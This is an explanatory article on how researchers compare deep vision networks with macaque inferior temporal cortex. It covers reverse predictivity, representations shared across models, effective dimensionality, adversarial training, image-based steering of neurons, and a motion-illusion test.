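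This favours surplus variation as an explanation for many unique features. It is also a problem for Bosch and colleagues, because the 20 networks had the same design, images and objective. Bosch and colleagues list random starting weights among the causes of systematic differences between networks, but a difference caused by a random seed is hard to describe as an adaptation.

Counting components overstates how much of a network's activity is idiosyncratic, because Chen and Bonner kept every component, including many that account for very little variance. The components that networks shared tended to account for more of it.

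Chen and Bonner found the same pattern in 19 networks of different designs and in nine networks with one design but different training tasks. In all three sets, brain scans tended to be better at predicting the components that other networks also predicted well, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.68. Correcting for the components' order of size lowered these correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40. Very few components were similar to the brain but specific to one network.

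Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal components, then measured its similarity to the visual cortex with RSA, which compares pairs of images. The similarity either barely changed or rose slightly, so this standard score was insensitive to nearly everything that made the networks different.

### The study of 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked a similar question with recordings from macaque IT, which makes their study closer to the York experiment. They analysed 162 image networks as follows:

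1. They ran 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object through each network and recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer.
2. For every pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the activations were.
3. They broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. A dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, so one dimension might have high weights for food and low weights for everything else.
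4. They paired each dimension with a partner in every other network and averaged the agreement between partners, with a correction for chance. The result is the dimension's universality.
5. They divided each network's dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 most model-specific.

The agreement between two dimensions with weights w and w′ is their squared cosine similarity:

agreement = (w · w′)² / (‖w‖² × ‖w′‖²)

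It equals 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional and 0 if no photograph has a positive weight in both. Across all 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same network typically had an agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across networks.

Mahner and colleagues then used each half to predict the responses of 157 IT sites in one macaque and 141 in another. The universal half predicted them significantly better (p < 0.001). They plot both halves' scores but do not state the size of the difference in the text. Networks with higher average universality also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.74.

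The behavioural test used 4.6 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. The universal half agreed with people's choices 42% of the time and the model-specific half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. The universal half's lead over guessing was roughly twice as large, but the model-specific half still carried some information about human judgments. These figures can't replace the effect size missing from the York abstract, because the task was different and the split was based on other networks instead of neurons.

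The two halves also differed in content. Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension and asked what the photographs had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food. The model-specific dimensions that people could interpret mostly reflected visual properties such as colour or texture.

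A preference for object categories does not fully explain the correlation between universality and IT prediction. That correlation stayed at 0.76 when Mahner and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each network's dimensions followed categories. The corresponding correlation for human judgments fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

Removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. This differs from Chen and Bonner's finding that shared components tend to be larger, probably because Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per network and so discarded most of the weak variation. If the unique units in the York networks resemble these model-specific dimensions, they could account for a large part of what those networks represent.

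Across 101 networks, average universality had almost no correlation with accuracy at naming objects (−0.04). Networks with more model-specific content were therefore neither better nor worse at the task, which gives little support to the idea that this content makes a network accurate. Switching off the model-specific dimensions would test that idea more directly.

### Shared among models and shared with the brain

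If networks and brains converge on the same features, researchers could identify the brain-like part of a network by comparing that network with others, without recording from any neurons. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* argues for a strong form of convergence, in which high-performing networks resemble brains because both have arrived at the same representations. The abstract for *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations*, a debate at the 2025 neuroscience conference CCN, also includes the converse claim that features specific to one model are not shared with humans. Bonner spoke for this "universal representation hypothesis", and Jenelle Feather, Alex Williams and Tal Golan spoke against it.

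The evidence supports a strong overlap between the features that models share with each other and those they share with the brain, but the overlap is not complete. Chen and Bonner found that untrained networks also have features in common, because natural images produce some of the same patterns in any network with random filters. Brain scans predicted these features much less well than the ones that trained networks share. Chen and Bonner also point out that networks trained to count red pixels would all share that feature, even though it would have little to do with the brain.

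The same could be true of ordinary networks. If most of them learn texture features from similar photographs, those features would be widely shared but still absent from IT. Mahner and colleagues may have missed this in their 162-model study because they predicted IT only in the forward direction, which does not penalise dimensions that IT lacks. Chen and Bonner scored each feature separately, but they used fMRI, which can miss information carried by individual neurons.

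Researchers could settle much of this by running the 162-model analysis in reverse, using the IT sites to predict each dimension. Muzellec and Kar's software can also predict one network from another, so researchers could use it for a similar test on single units. If other networks predicted a unit well but IT neurons did not, that would suggest the unit reflects the networks' shared training or design. If neither predicted it well, surplus variation would be the likelier explanation.

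## What raises and lowers the reverse score

Muzellec and Kar write in their preprint's abstract that feature dimensionality, the training objective and adversarial robustness (a network's resistance to tiny image changes designed to fool it) influence reverse predictivity. They do not say in the abstract whether each one raises or lowers the score, or by how much.

Muzellec gave more detail in a talk at York University. According to the summary of *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, increasing a network's capacity (roughly, its size) or optimising it for a single task improved forward predictivity but reduced reverse predictivity. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks could improve both. Dodaro (2026), in *CIAN Seminars*, reports the same findings and dates the talk to 6 February 2026. Neither source gives figures.

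Forward predictivity stops improving once task performance is high enough. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) cites work by Linsley, Feng and Serre, who found that networks with more than about 70% accuracy explain less of the variance in high-level visual neurons. If further task training also lowers the reverse score at that stage, the most accurate networks are getting worse on both measures.

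### Effective dimensionality

A layer with thousands of units may vary in far fewer independent ways, because many units respond alike. Effective dimensionality estimates how many. Researchers first split the layer's activity into principal components and measure the variance λ along each one. Then they calculate:

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If three components have equal variance, the effective dimensionality is 3²/3, or 3. If one component has all the variance, it is 1. The four units in the earlier example carry a, b, a + b and c. Their components have variances of 3, 1 and 1, so the effective dimensionality is 25/11, or about 2.3. This is lower than the number of components, 3, because components with less variance count for less.

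High dimensionality tends to help forward prediction. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, explain why with a simulation. A model with one dimension can predict at most one dimension of brain activity, and only if it is the right one. A model with many dimensions is more likely to include the ones the brain uses, even if it has many others. They then examined 568 layers from real networks, mostly ResNets, using recordings from 168 IT sites of responses to 3,200 images. They found that layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted the neurons better, even when they controlled for depth and the number of parameters.

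*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) found a similar pattern in models of the mouse's primary visual cortex. The models that predicted neurons best tended to spread their variance more evenly across dimensions (a correlation of −0.81 between accuracy and how steeply the variance fell off). For audio models, *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* found a correlation between dimensionality and forward predictivity, but concluded that dimensionality does not explain the differences between models.

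In the reverse direction, each extra dimension is one more thing that must be predicted from the neurons. Deleting the unit that carries c lowers the example's effective dimensionality from 2.3 to 1.6 and raises its mean reverse score from 75% to 100%. This could explain why larger networks score higher in the forward direction but lower in the reverse.

Effective dimensionality can also change while the reverse score stays the same. If the unit carrying c responded three times as strongly, one component would dominate and effective dimensionality would drop to about 1.9, but the reverse score would stay at 75%. Elmoznino and Bonner warn that normalisation can arbitrarily rescale the variance of any dimension, and that researchers should compare effective dimensionality only between networks of similar design.

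Comparing a network's dimensionality with a brain's is harder still, because small samples make it look too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give an approximate formula for P images and Q neurons:

1 / measured value ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

If IT and a network layer both had a true dimensionality of 50, measurements with 3,200 images would give about 38 for IT from 168 recording sites and about 49 for a layer with 50,000 units. The network would wrongly appear to have more dimensions than IT. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimate, which stayed nearly constant when they reduced the number of images or neurons in four sets of brain recordings, including one from macaque IT.

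### Training against adversarial images

An adversarial image is a picture with a change too small for a person to notice that makes a network give the wrong answer. A photograph of a dog might look the same as before, yet the network now labels it a car. Adversarial training uses such pictures to make the network more robust. For each training image, the algorithm:

1. calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's error,
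2. changes the pixels to make the error as large as possible, while keeping the total change below a fixed limit,
3. adjusts the network's weights so that it names the altered picture correctly.

In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise the average over all images of:

max error(x + δ, correct label), with the size of δ at most ε

Here x is the image, δ is the change to it and ε is the limit.

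Mineault reports that Muzellec and Kar found higher reverse scores in adversarially trained networks. He suggests that networks are less constrained than brains and so pick up many brittle features, which work on familiar photographs but do not generalise. For example, a faint texture might distinguish most dogs from most cars, but a tiny change to the pixels can make it indicate the wrong category. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on such features. If IT also lacks them, its neurons should predict a larger share of what remains in the network.

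Other work supports a link between robustness and IT. In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023), Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks to resemble IT more closely, which made the networks more robust. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* reports that a robust network controlled the firing of IT neurons more precisely than a standard one in image-synthesis tests.

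Robustness can reduce accuracy in the forward direction. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models* tested networks together with the mappings that turn their activations into predicted brain responses. Tiny changes to an image often altered the predictions greatly. Adversarial training made the predictions more stable but less accurate. Mappings that used only a few of the network's features improved stability without this loss, so some of the instability came from the mapping.

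A loss of dimensions alone would also raise reverse scores and lower forward scores. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing a robust network with an ordinary one of the same design and effective dimensionality. If the robust network still had the higher reverse score, the loss of brittle features would be the better explanation.

### Training for memorability

The evidence for training on several tasks comes from an earlier conference paper from Kar's laboratory, *Constraining vision models to predict image memorability yields significant gains* (Ahuja, Ziaee and colleagues, 2024). Some images are consistently easier for people to remember than others, and IT activity partly predicts which. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to predict this memorability as well as object categories. It explained more of the variance in IT than a network trained on categories alone.

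Ziaee, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) found in *Distinct contributions of memorability and object recognition to the representational goals* that networks optimised for memorability had fewer units unlike the brain, which bears on the reverse direction. These networks also explained variance in IT that recognition networks missed. According to the paper's significance statement, networks trained on both tasks matched IT best. They stayed about as close to people's object recognition performance as before, and predicted human memorability better than networks trained on memorability alone.

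A gain in both directions is stronger evidence than a gain in the reverse direction alone. A network can raise its reverse score by losing features, but losing features should not help it predict neurons, except by slightly reducing overfitting. To predict more of IT's activity, a network normally needs features it previously lacked or represented too weakly. The abstract does not report the size of either gain. The study also covers only one pair of tasks, so it does not show that adding a different meaningful task would help.

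### The Toronto experiment

Kostousov and colleagues at the University of Toronto changed a network's dimensionality directly, which makes their experiment the clearest test of its influence. Their ResNet-50 learned to match altered versions of the same photograph, a method called contrastive learning. For one altered version, the error is:

error = −ln( e^(s⁺/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the outputs for the two versions of the same photograph. The denominator sums over the similarities s to all the candidates in the batch, including versions of other photographs. The constant τ, set to 0.2, controls how strongly the error depends on differences in similarity. The error is small when the network can pick out the matching version from the rest.

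Kostousov and colleagues added a penalty that controlled how quickly variance falls off from the largest principal component to the smaller ones. They assumed that the fall roughly follows a power law, in which the variance of component i is proportional to 1/i^α. A larger exponent α means a steeper fall and fewer effective dimensions. The full training error was:

total error = contrastive error + weight × |α − target|

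They estimated α from components 5 to 15, where the power law fitted best. They trained the network for 200 passes through a set of 100 photographs from each of 1,000 categories, with a fifth held back for validation. To keep training stable, they introduced the penalty after the first ten passes. They applied it to one layer near the end of the network, in a block that Muzellec and Kar had found to predict neurons especially well.

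They then measured both scores on the same layer, using responses to 3,200 images recorded at 168 macaque IT sites. They fitted ridge regressions in each direction with five-fold cross-validation and corrected the scores for noise. They did not use the neural data in training, so the network could not have learned the quirks of these recordings.

The reverse score rose from 12% to 29%, and the index from about 20% to 31%, at the strongest penalty, in networks with the steepest fall in variance (an exponent between 1.2 and 1.6). Scores improved for most of the layer's units, but the worst-predicted fifth gained much less than the best-predicted fifth. Effective dimensionality fell as the exponent rose.

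When the penalty left the exponent close to its original value, the reverse score was lower than in the original network. Adding a penalty was therefore not enough to raise the score, and the improvement went with the steeper fall in variance.

A calculation shows how much steepness alone could do. Suppose that a layer has 100 components, every unit mixes them in proportion to their size, and the recorded neurons perfectly predict the ten largest components but none of the others:

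| Exponent α | Variance of the tenth component, relative to the first | Effective dimensionality | Reverse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 67 | 27% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 16 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 5 | 83% |

In all three rows, the neurons predict the same ten components and do not predict the same 90. The reverse score triples only because the unpredicted components become smaller. Retraining a real network also changes what its components represent, so the Toronto gain may have other causes too. But the calculation shows that a large gain is possible even if the network learns nothing new that it shares with the brain.

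Judging by the index and reverse scores that Kostousov and colleagues report, the forward score fell from at least 44%, and possibly about 60%, to roughly a third after retraining. These estimates are rough, but they suggest a larger loss than the "modest" one the researchers describe. The loss depended more on the penalty's weight than on the exponent, so the penalty probably did more to the network than make the variance fall more steeply.

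Among the best-predicted fifth of units, neurons and units predicted each other about equally well at intermediate exponents. At the highest exponents, the asymmetry reversed, with neurons explaining 45% of the variance in these units and the units explaining 37% of the variance in the neurons. The gap closed partly because forward prediction, from units to neurons, was worse.

The scores also kept rising after the exponent passed 1, a value that other researchers had measured in the visual cortex. As Mineault explains, a study of mouse V1 argued that this value is a compromise. With a smaller exponent, tiny changes in an image could cause abrupt changes in the response, while with a larger one, the neurons could represent less. A later study found a similar value in macaque V1. If IT also has an exponent near 1, the networks with the best index had larger exponents than IT. IT could differ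 from V1, though, so this is only a reason for caution.

Kostousov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of network, one layer and one set of recordings. They also tested only exponents above the original network's. Testing a network with a lower exponent, and so a flatter fall, would be useful because the forward studies suggest that it might predict neurons better but be harder to predict from them.

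### Does a higher score mean a more brain-like network?

In its release, York University offers developers the toolkit to help them improve their networks. Muzellec and Kar recommend optimising neural prediction while also ensuring symmetry with the brain. Developers who train or select networks for a high score on the test may find ways to raise it that do not make the networks more like a brain.

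The example with a, b and c shows both how this could happen and how the index helps. The two recorded neurons still carry a and b:

| Units in the layer | Forward score | Mean reverse score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, a + b, c | 100% | 75% | 85.7% |
| a, b, a + b | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| a | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

Deleting the unit that carries c gives a perfect reverse score without lowering the forward score. Keeping only the unit that carries a also gives a perfect reverse score, but the network can no longer predict the second neuron. The reverse score alone therefore rates these two layers equally. The index ranks the single-unit layer below even the original layer, so it penalizes a network for discarding too much.

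The calculation alone cannot establish whether the middle layer's 100% reflects a real match with IT. If no neuron in IT carries c, deleting the unit removes a real mismatch. If IT neurons that the electrodes missed do carry c, the deletion makes the network less like IT, yet the index still rises. The network might also need c for its task. If c is the fine texture that separates a zebra from a horse, for example, the network could no longer make a distinction that monkeys can make. This failure would not affect the index, which includes no measure of behaviour.

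Copying units can also raise the index. Adding the six extra copies of unit 1 described earlier would raise the original layer's index to 94.7%.

When the two scores are far apart, a small gain in the reverse score can also offset a large loss in the forward score. With a forward score of 60% and a reverse score of 12%, the index is 20%. If the reverse score rose to 13%, the forward score could drop to about 43% without lowering the index. A network can therefore get a higher index despite becoming much worse at predicting neurons, so researchers should report both scores alongside the index.

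Even with two separate scores, researchers cannot tell which features a network and a brain share. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) examined this in the forward direction, using brain scans from eight people who had viewed the same photographs. Its method finds the reproducible dimensions of a person's brain response, then measures how well a network predicts each one. In some cases, a trained network and one with random weights had similar overall accuracy but predicted different dimensions. Similarly, an average reverse score of 29% could come from many different sets of units.

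A developer can raise the reverse score simply by making a layer represent less, so Feather and colleagues' defence of the forward score against tuning is weaker for the reverse score. Training networks to match IT directly also has limits. When Dapello and colleagues did this, the benefits did not extend to object categories missing from the neural data.

To test whether compression explains results like Toronto's, researchers could shrink the original network's smaller principal components, without any retraining, and measure both scores again. If the reverse score was also 29%, compression alone would be enough to explain the retrained network's gain. If the retrained network scored higher than the compressed one, and also predicted people's recognition errors more accurately on new kinds of object, the case that it had become more like the brain would be much stronger.

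## Whether a model that predicts the brain works like it

Researchers often treat a good forward score as evidence that a network works like IT. Muzellec and Kar use the reverse test to challenge that inference. In York University's release, Kar says that if prediction fails in the reverse direction, the models are not good hypotheses about the brain. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

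1. A model that works like a monkey's visual system should be exchangeable with another monkey's visual system.
2. Two monkeys' neurons predict each other about equally well in both directions.
3. Networks predict a monkey's neurons much better than the neurons predict the networks' units.
4. The networks therefore contain components that the brain does not use.

### Why prediction alone is not enough

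Feather and colleagues point out that behaviour cannot identify a mechanism, because different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Neural responses present the same problem, because different networks can make the same predictions of them.

*System identification of neural systems* replaced the brain recordings with activity from networks of known structure, then tested whether linear regression and CKA could identify the right model. Their success rate varied considerably. A separate project, described in Neuroscience News' *How to Figure Out What You Don’t Know*, found that many models of neural activity over time predicted data equally well without matching the correct hypothesis. The researchers got better results by fitting models to different samples of the data and keeping only the features that recurred.

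Feather and colleagues argue that no science can prove a model identical to the thing it describes, and that researchers can only rule models out. Prediction is still useful for this, because a network that predicts the inferior temporal (IT) cortex badly is a poor model of it. The reverse test gives researchers a second way to rule a network out.

### Must a model be exchangeable with a brain?

The exchangeability requirement comes from the differences between individual brains. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* notes that the estimated number of neurons in the human neocortex varies by up to a factor of two between people. There is no single ideal brain for a model to copy, so the paper's test is whether a model could "masquerade" as one more member of the population.

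Requiring every part of a model to match something in the brain may be too much to ask. A mechanical model of the solar system can reproduce the planets' motions, although planets have no gears. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that certain neural networks are good mechanistic models. They describe mechanistic modelling as working out a system's parts, organisation and activities, and how these produce its behaviour. A network could explain part of the visual system in this way and still have surplus units, as long as researchers knew which units belonged to the explanation.

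The forward score doesn't identify those units, but the reverse scores at least suggest candidates. A model therefore doesn't have to be exchangeable to be useful, but exchangeability is a fair requirement for the claim that a whole layer works like IT.

Feather and colleagues suggest that a model might resemble an average brain more than any individual one. Such a model could predict a monkey's neurons better than a second monkey does. But this would not explain a low reverse score, because features that most brains share should be easy to predict from any of those brains.

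The other two premises are about measurements, and limited, noisy recordings could explain much of both results. But Kostousov and colleagues raised the reverse score on the same recordings by retraining the network, so the score also depends on what the network represents.

### From "not predictable" to "not used"

The York team words its conclusion with varying confidence. In the release, Kar says networks partly use strategies that the brain "may not use", while Muzellec says they rely on components that the brain "does not appear to use". The preprint's phrase "biologically inaccessible dimensions" goes further than either. The test itself measures something narrower than any of these:

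| Claim about a model unit | What researchers still have to rule out |
|---|---|
| No weighted sum of the recorded IT sites predicts it well | Nothing, because this is what the test measures |
| No weighted sum of IT neurons predicts it well | Neurons the electrodes missed, and signals hidden by noise |
| IT does not carry the feature in any form | Codes that a weighted sum cannot read |
| The brain does not represent the feature | Signals in other areas, such as V4 |

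A brain area can carry a signal for a feature even if that signal plays no part in the animal's decision. To show that the brain uses the feature, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the animal's choices change.

The phrase "rely on" raises the same issue for the network, because a regression from neurons to units does not test whether the network's answers would get worse without a unit. The York team's best evidence about use is the link between units' reverse scores and behaviour. This link supports the claim that the worst-predicted units have less to do with primates' object recognition, but it does not show that brains never use the features those units carry.

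It is also risky to decide in advance which features IT should respond to. Feather and colleagues argue that sensitivity to backgrounds does not make a network unlike IT, because IT also carries information beyond an object's category. They were replying to critics who, by their account, had said that networks predict IT largely because both respond to backgrounds.

### Steering neurons with synthetic images

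A group at Harvard has tested the link between prediction and mechanism without reversing the regression. They used each network to design images that should make a neuron fire at a chosen level, then showed the images to the monkey. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with a version trained on adversarial images. They recorded from parts of IT that respond to faces:

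1. They fitted a regression from each network to each recording site, using responses to 800 photographs.
2. They selected the five most reliable sites. The two networks had predicted many of the sites almost equally well on new photographs.
3. They started from ten photographs and made 11 versions of each, altered in steps so that the network predicted a weaker, similar or stronger response.
4. They showed the altered images to the monkey the next day and compared its neurons' responses with the predictions.

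Feature accentuation alters the images by calculating how each change would affect the predicted response. It uses no separate image generator, so the changes reflect the features the fitted model depends on.

| Network | Correlation in the first monkey | Correlation in the second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The values are averages over five sites in each animal. In the first monkey, they correspond to roughly 73% and 22% of the variance in the responses, although the two networks had looked almost equivalent. The robust network mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed textures such as hair and fur.

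The group later extended the experiment to five macaques, ten networks and neurons in V3, V4 and IT (Wang, 2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*). All the networks except AlexNet predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but the altered images they produced looked very different. Adversarially trained ResNets and Vision Transformers steered the neurons most consistently, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The benefit of adversarial training is therefore not limited to ResNet-50 or face-responsive neurons.

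The group reports in *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, October 2026) that some of the target firing rates were far beyond a neuron's normal range. A model is likely to fail at those rates if it has learned only what tends to accompany the neuron's preferred feature in ordinary photographs.

These results qualify Feather and colleagues' claim that a model that reliably predicts a system can also control it. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes successful control in four experiments on three animals. Researchers used a model to alter images so that they pushed the joint activity of ten IT sites in directions chosen beforehand. The activity moved several times as far in the intended direction as in unintended ones, and the changes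 to the images were almost invisible. But the Harvard comparison shows that a good forward score does not guarantee such control.

Steering and reverse predictivity detect different faults. Steering can expose a feature that the forward regression wrongly relies on, but not a unit that the regression ignores. A network could therefore be used to steer neurons perfectly even if most of its units had no counterpart in IT. Adversarial training seems to help on both tests, since Mineault reports that it also raises reverse scores.

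### Why a good predictor can steer badly

In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the weights in the forward regression. The predicted response is the weighted sum w · x, where x holds the features of an image and w the weights. If a feature hardly varies across natural images, an error in its weight hardly affects the predictions. To steer a neuron, however, the researcher changes the image's features in the direction of w, so a feature with a large mistaken weight changes a lot.

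Suppose a neuron responds only to roundness, a. Across natural images a has a variance of 1, while fine texture, c, varies independently with a variance of only 0.01. The fitted model predicts a + kc, where k is a mistaken weight. A researcher who follows the weights changes c by k for every change of 1 in a. The predicted response then rises by 1 + k², but the real one rises by only 1:

| Mistaken weight k | Variance explained on natural images | Share of the intended change that occurs |
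|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 92% | 10% |

The third model would score very well on the standard test but be almost useless for steering. Without noise, the neuron's response would still rise steadily, though much less than intended. In a real recording, noise can easily hide such a small change, which lowers the correlation.

The theory also explains two other findings from the Harvard experiments. Networks that steered badly tended to produce fine-grained patterns. Natural images vary least in this kind of detail, and the weights on it are least certain. Yet some of these networks could predict which images from other networks would work. In the example, the third model correctly predicts the response to an image in which only roundness has changed, because its mistaken weight on texture then has no effect.

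This makes it harder to interpret poor steering as evidence about mechanism. The regression may be partly at fault, and fitting the weights differently might let an ordinary ResNet-50 steer much better. Wang and colleagues use the theory to predict which weights are likely to be wrong, given the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the neurons. Prince and colleagues are also testing how other regressions affect steering. Still, they treated both networks the same way, so something about the robust network's features must make the right weights easier to find.

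### Choosing images on which models disagree

In the example, natural images hardly distinguish a model that predicts a from one that predicts a + 3c. An image with a = 1 and c = −1 does distinguish them, because the first model predicts a response of 1 and the second a response of −2. In an August 2026 review of the approach in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, and colleagues recommend choosing such "controversial" images.

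In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Kriegeskorte illustrates the approach with handwritten digits. People and models both classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so researchers can't tell from the results which model is closest to human vision. They can instead create an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, then ask people what they see.

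Ordinary images of objects can have the same problem. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, by Storrs, Kietzmann, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, found that none of nine network designs was clearly worse than the others after training and fitting.

The Harvard group also used controversial images. In *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, Wang (2025) describes images that the standard ResNet-50 predicted would raise a neuron's firing and the robust one predicted would lower it. The neurons fired less, as the robust network predicted, and fired more when the two predictions were reversed. Wang concludes that the two networks share the features needed to predict responses to natural images, but that the predictive features found only in the standard network are more often spurious.

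*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) compares models using metamers, which are different images that produce the same response. For a given photograph, the researchers create a new image that leaves the predicted brain responses of every model in one family of designs roughly unchanged. They then check whether models from other families also predict no change. Two models can be equally accurate on photographs and still differ in which image changes leave their predictions the same.

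Controversial images can look very strange, so a model could lose on them and still better explain how people see everyday objects. Testing on them also only ranks the models in the comparison, all of which may be wrong. But a correct model of a mechanism should predict what happens under unusual conditions, and researchers can keep adding new models. Testing on both natural and controversial images is safest, because each kind can reveal errors that the other misses.

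The same approach could test the York team's conclusion directly. Researchers could create pairs of images that produce very different responses in a network's unique units but nearly the same responses in its common units. If IT neurons responded differently to the two images in a pair, at least some information about the difference would be reaching IT. If neither the neurons' responses nor the monkey's choices changed across many pairs, the evidence that the brain does not use those features would be much stronger.

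### An illusion that networks do not share

Reverse predictivity tests for features that a network has and a brain lacks. In a second study, Kar's laboratory looked for an effect in the brain that networks fail to reproduce. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, used the motion aftereffect, an illusion in which a still object seems shifted in the opposite direction after a person has watched something move. *Current Biology* published the study, and Neuroscience News covered it in October in *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026).

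Twenty-two people watched stripes drift left or right, for 30 seconds at first and then for 3 seconds at a time. They then saw a still image of an object for 100 milliseconds and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted left by an average of 0.20 degrees of visual angle after rightward motion, and right by 0.13 degrees after leftward motion.

The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict an object's position from macaque IT activity recorded before the monkeys had watched any motion. They then applied it unchanged to the responses that followed the drifting stripes. The predicted position shifted left by 0.71 degrees after rightward motion and right by 0.14 degrees after leftward motion, but the second shift was not statistically significant. The evidence from IT is therefore clear for only one of the two directions. The monkeys also did not indicate where they saw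 the objects, so the comparison is between monkeys' neurons and people's reports.

An ordinary image network cannot show the illusion, because it has no memory of earlier images and always responds to the same picture in the same way. The researchers therefore made the units in five image networks respond less and less during prolonged motion, at rates they had measured in IT neurons. They also tested SlowFast and ConvRNN, two networks for recognising actions in video. The table gives the difference between the horizontal positions after leftward and rightward motion:

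| System | Difference in position |
|---|---|
| People's reports | 0.33° |
| Macaque IT | 0.84° |
| SlowFast | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN and the five image networks | 0.002° or less in either direction |

SlowFast's shift was in the same direction as the illusion but only about a seventeenth as large as people's. This 2026 result gives little support for treating SlowFast and IT as alike, although an earlier abstract from the same project was titled *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models*.

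The networks failed even though they contained enough information about position. For example, the positions that a linear regression read from VGG-16 had correlations of 0.84 (horizontal) and 0.87 (vertical) with the true ones, compared with about 0.60 and 0.68 for IT. The networks differ from IT in how recent experience changes the code for position.

Yakubovskaya and colleagues then estimated how motion had transformed the pattern of activity in IT and applied that transformation to the features of three image networks. The shift appeared in all three. This shows that the networks' features can represent the illusion, but it doesn't explain how a brain produces it, because the transformation came from the brain data. The researchers suggest that the networks lack an interaction between motion and form signals, combined with responses that depend on recent history. They have not yet built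 a network that works this way.

The study also illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it. After the motion, the positions read from IT became less consistent with the earlier ones, while people's reports stayed highly consistent. Yakubovskaya and colleagues infer that areas after IT may transform the signal further, and that behaviour may not depend directly on the position information in IT.

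A network could have perfect forward and reverse scores on still images and yet fail this test. The usual scores are calculated for each image separately, using responses averaged over repeated showings, which removes most effects of what the animal saw beforehand.

### The practical claims in the release

York University links the reverse test to autism research, clinical work and models of other brain functions. The study supports some of the release's claims much more directly than others:

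| Claim | Direct evidence from the York study |
|---|---|
| Some parts of a network match brain activity better than others | Yes, for macaque IT and images of ten kinds of object |
| The matching parts predict human behaviour better | Yes, for choices between objects |
| The test will help autism research | None reported |
| More brain-like models could help people with autism or post-traumatic stress disorder | None reported |
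| Mismatches would also matter for models of hearing, language and movement | None, because the team tested only vision |

Kar expects the work to benefit autism research because the laboratory uses models of the neurotypical brain as a baseline. If the baseline contains features that neurotypical brains lack, researchers could mistake a fault in the model for a difference between autistic and neurotypical people. Removing the unique units might reduce this risk. To test that, researchers would need to check whether the remaining units predict how autistic and neurotypical people differ, not only how people perform on average. Help for people with post-traumatic stress disorder is even more speculative, because the release includes no task, model or treatment that would lead to it.

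York University also describes the use of current models in experiments and in understanding human behaviour as "fraught", but whether it is depends on the purpose. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025), for example, a model guides electrical stimulation of the brain. The model has to predict the effect of stimulating a site correctly, but surplus units elsewhere in the network may do no harm. A researcher who wants to explain how people recognise objects has more reason to worry about those units.

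Feather and colleagues report that models of hearing and language still predict human brain activity less well than other people's brain activity does. This is a shortfall in forward prediction. The reverse gap could be larger or smaller in networks that process sound or text than in image networks, and the York results give no basis for estimating it.

The release also warns that the gap between brains and models will widen and compound if researchers do not correct it. Muzellec found that larger or more specialised networks tend to have lower reverse scores, which offers some support for a widening gap. But training on several meaningful tasks could improve both scores, so the gap need not grow as networks improve. Comparing existing networks cannot test the forecast that the gap will compound.
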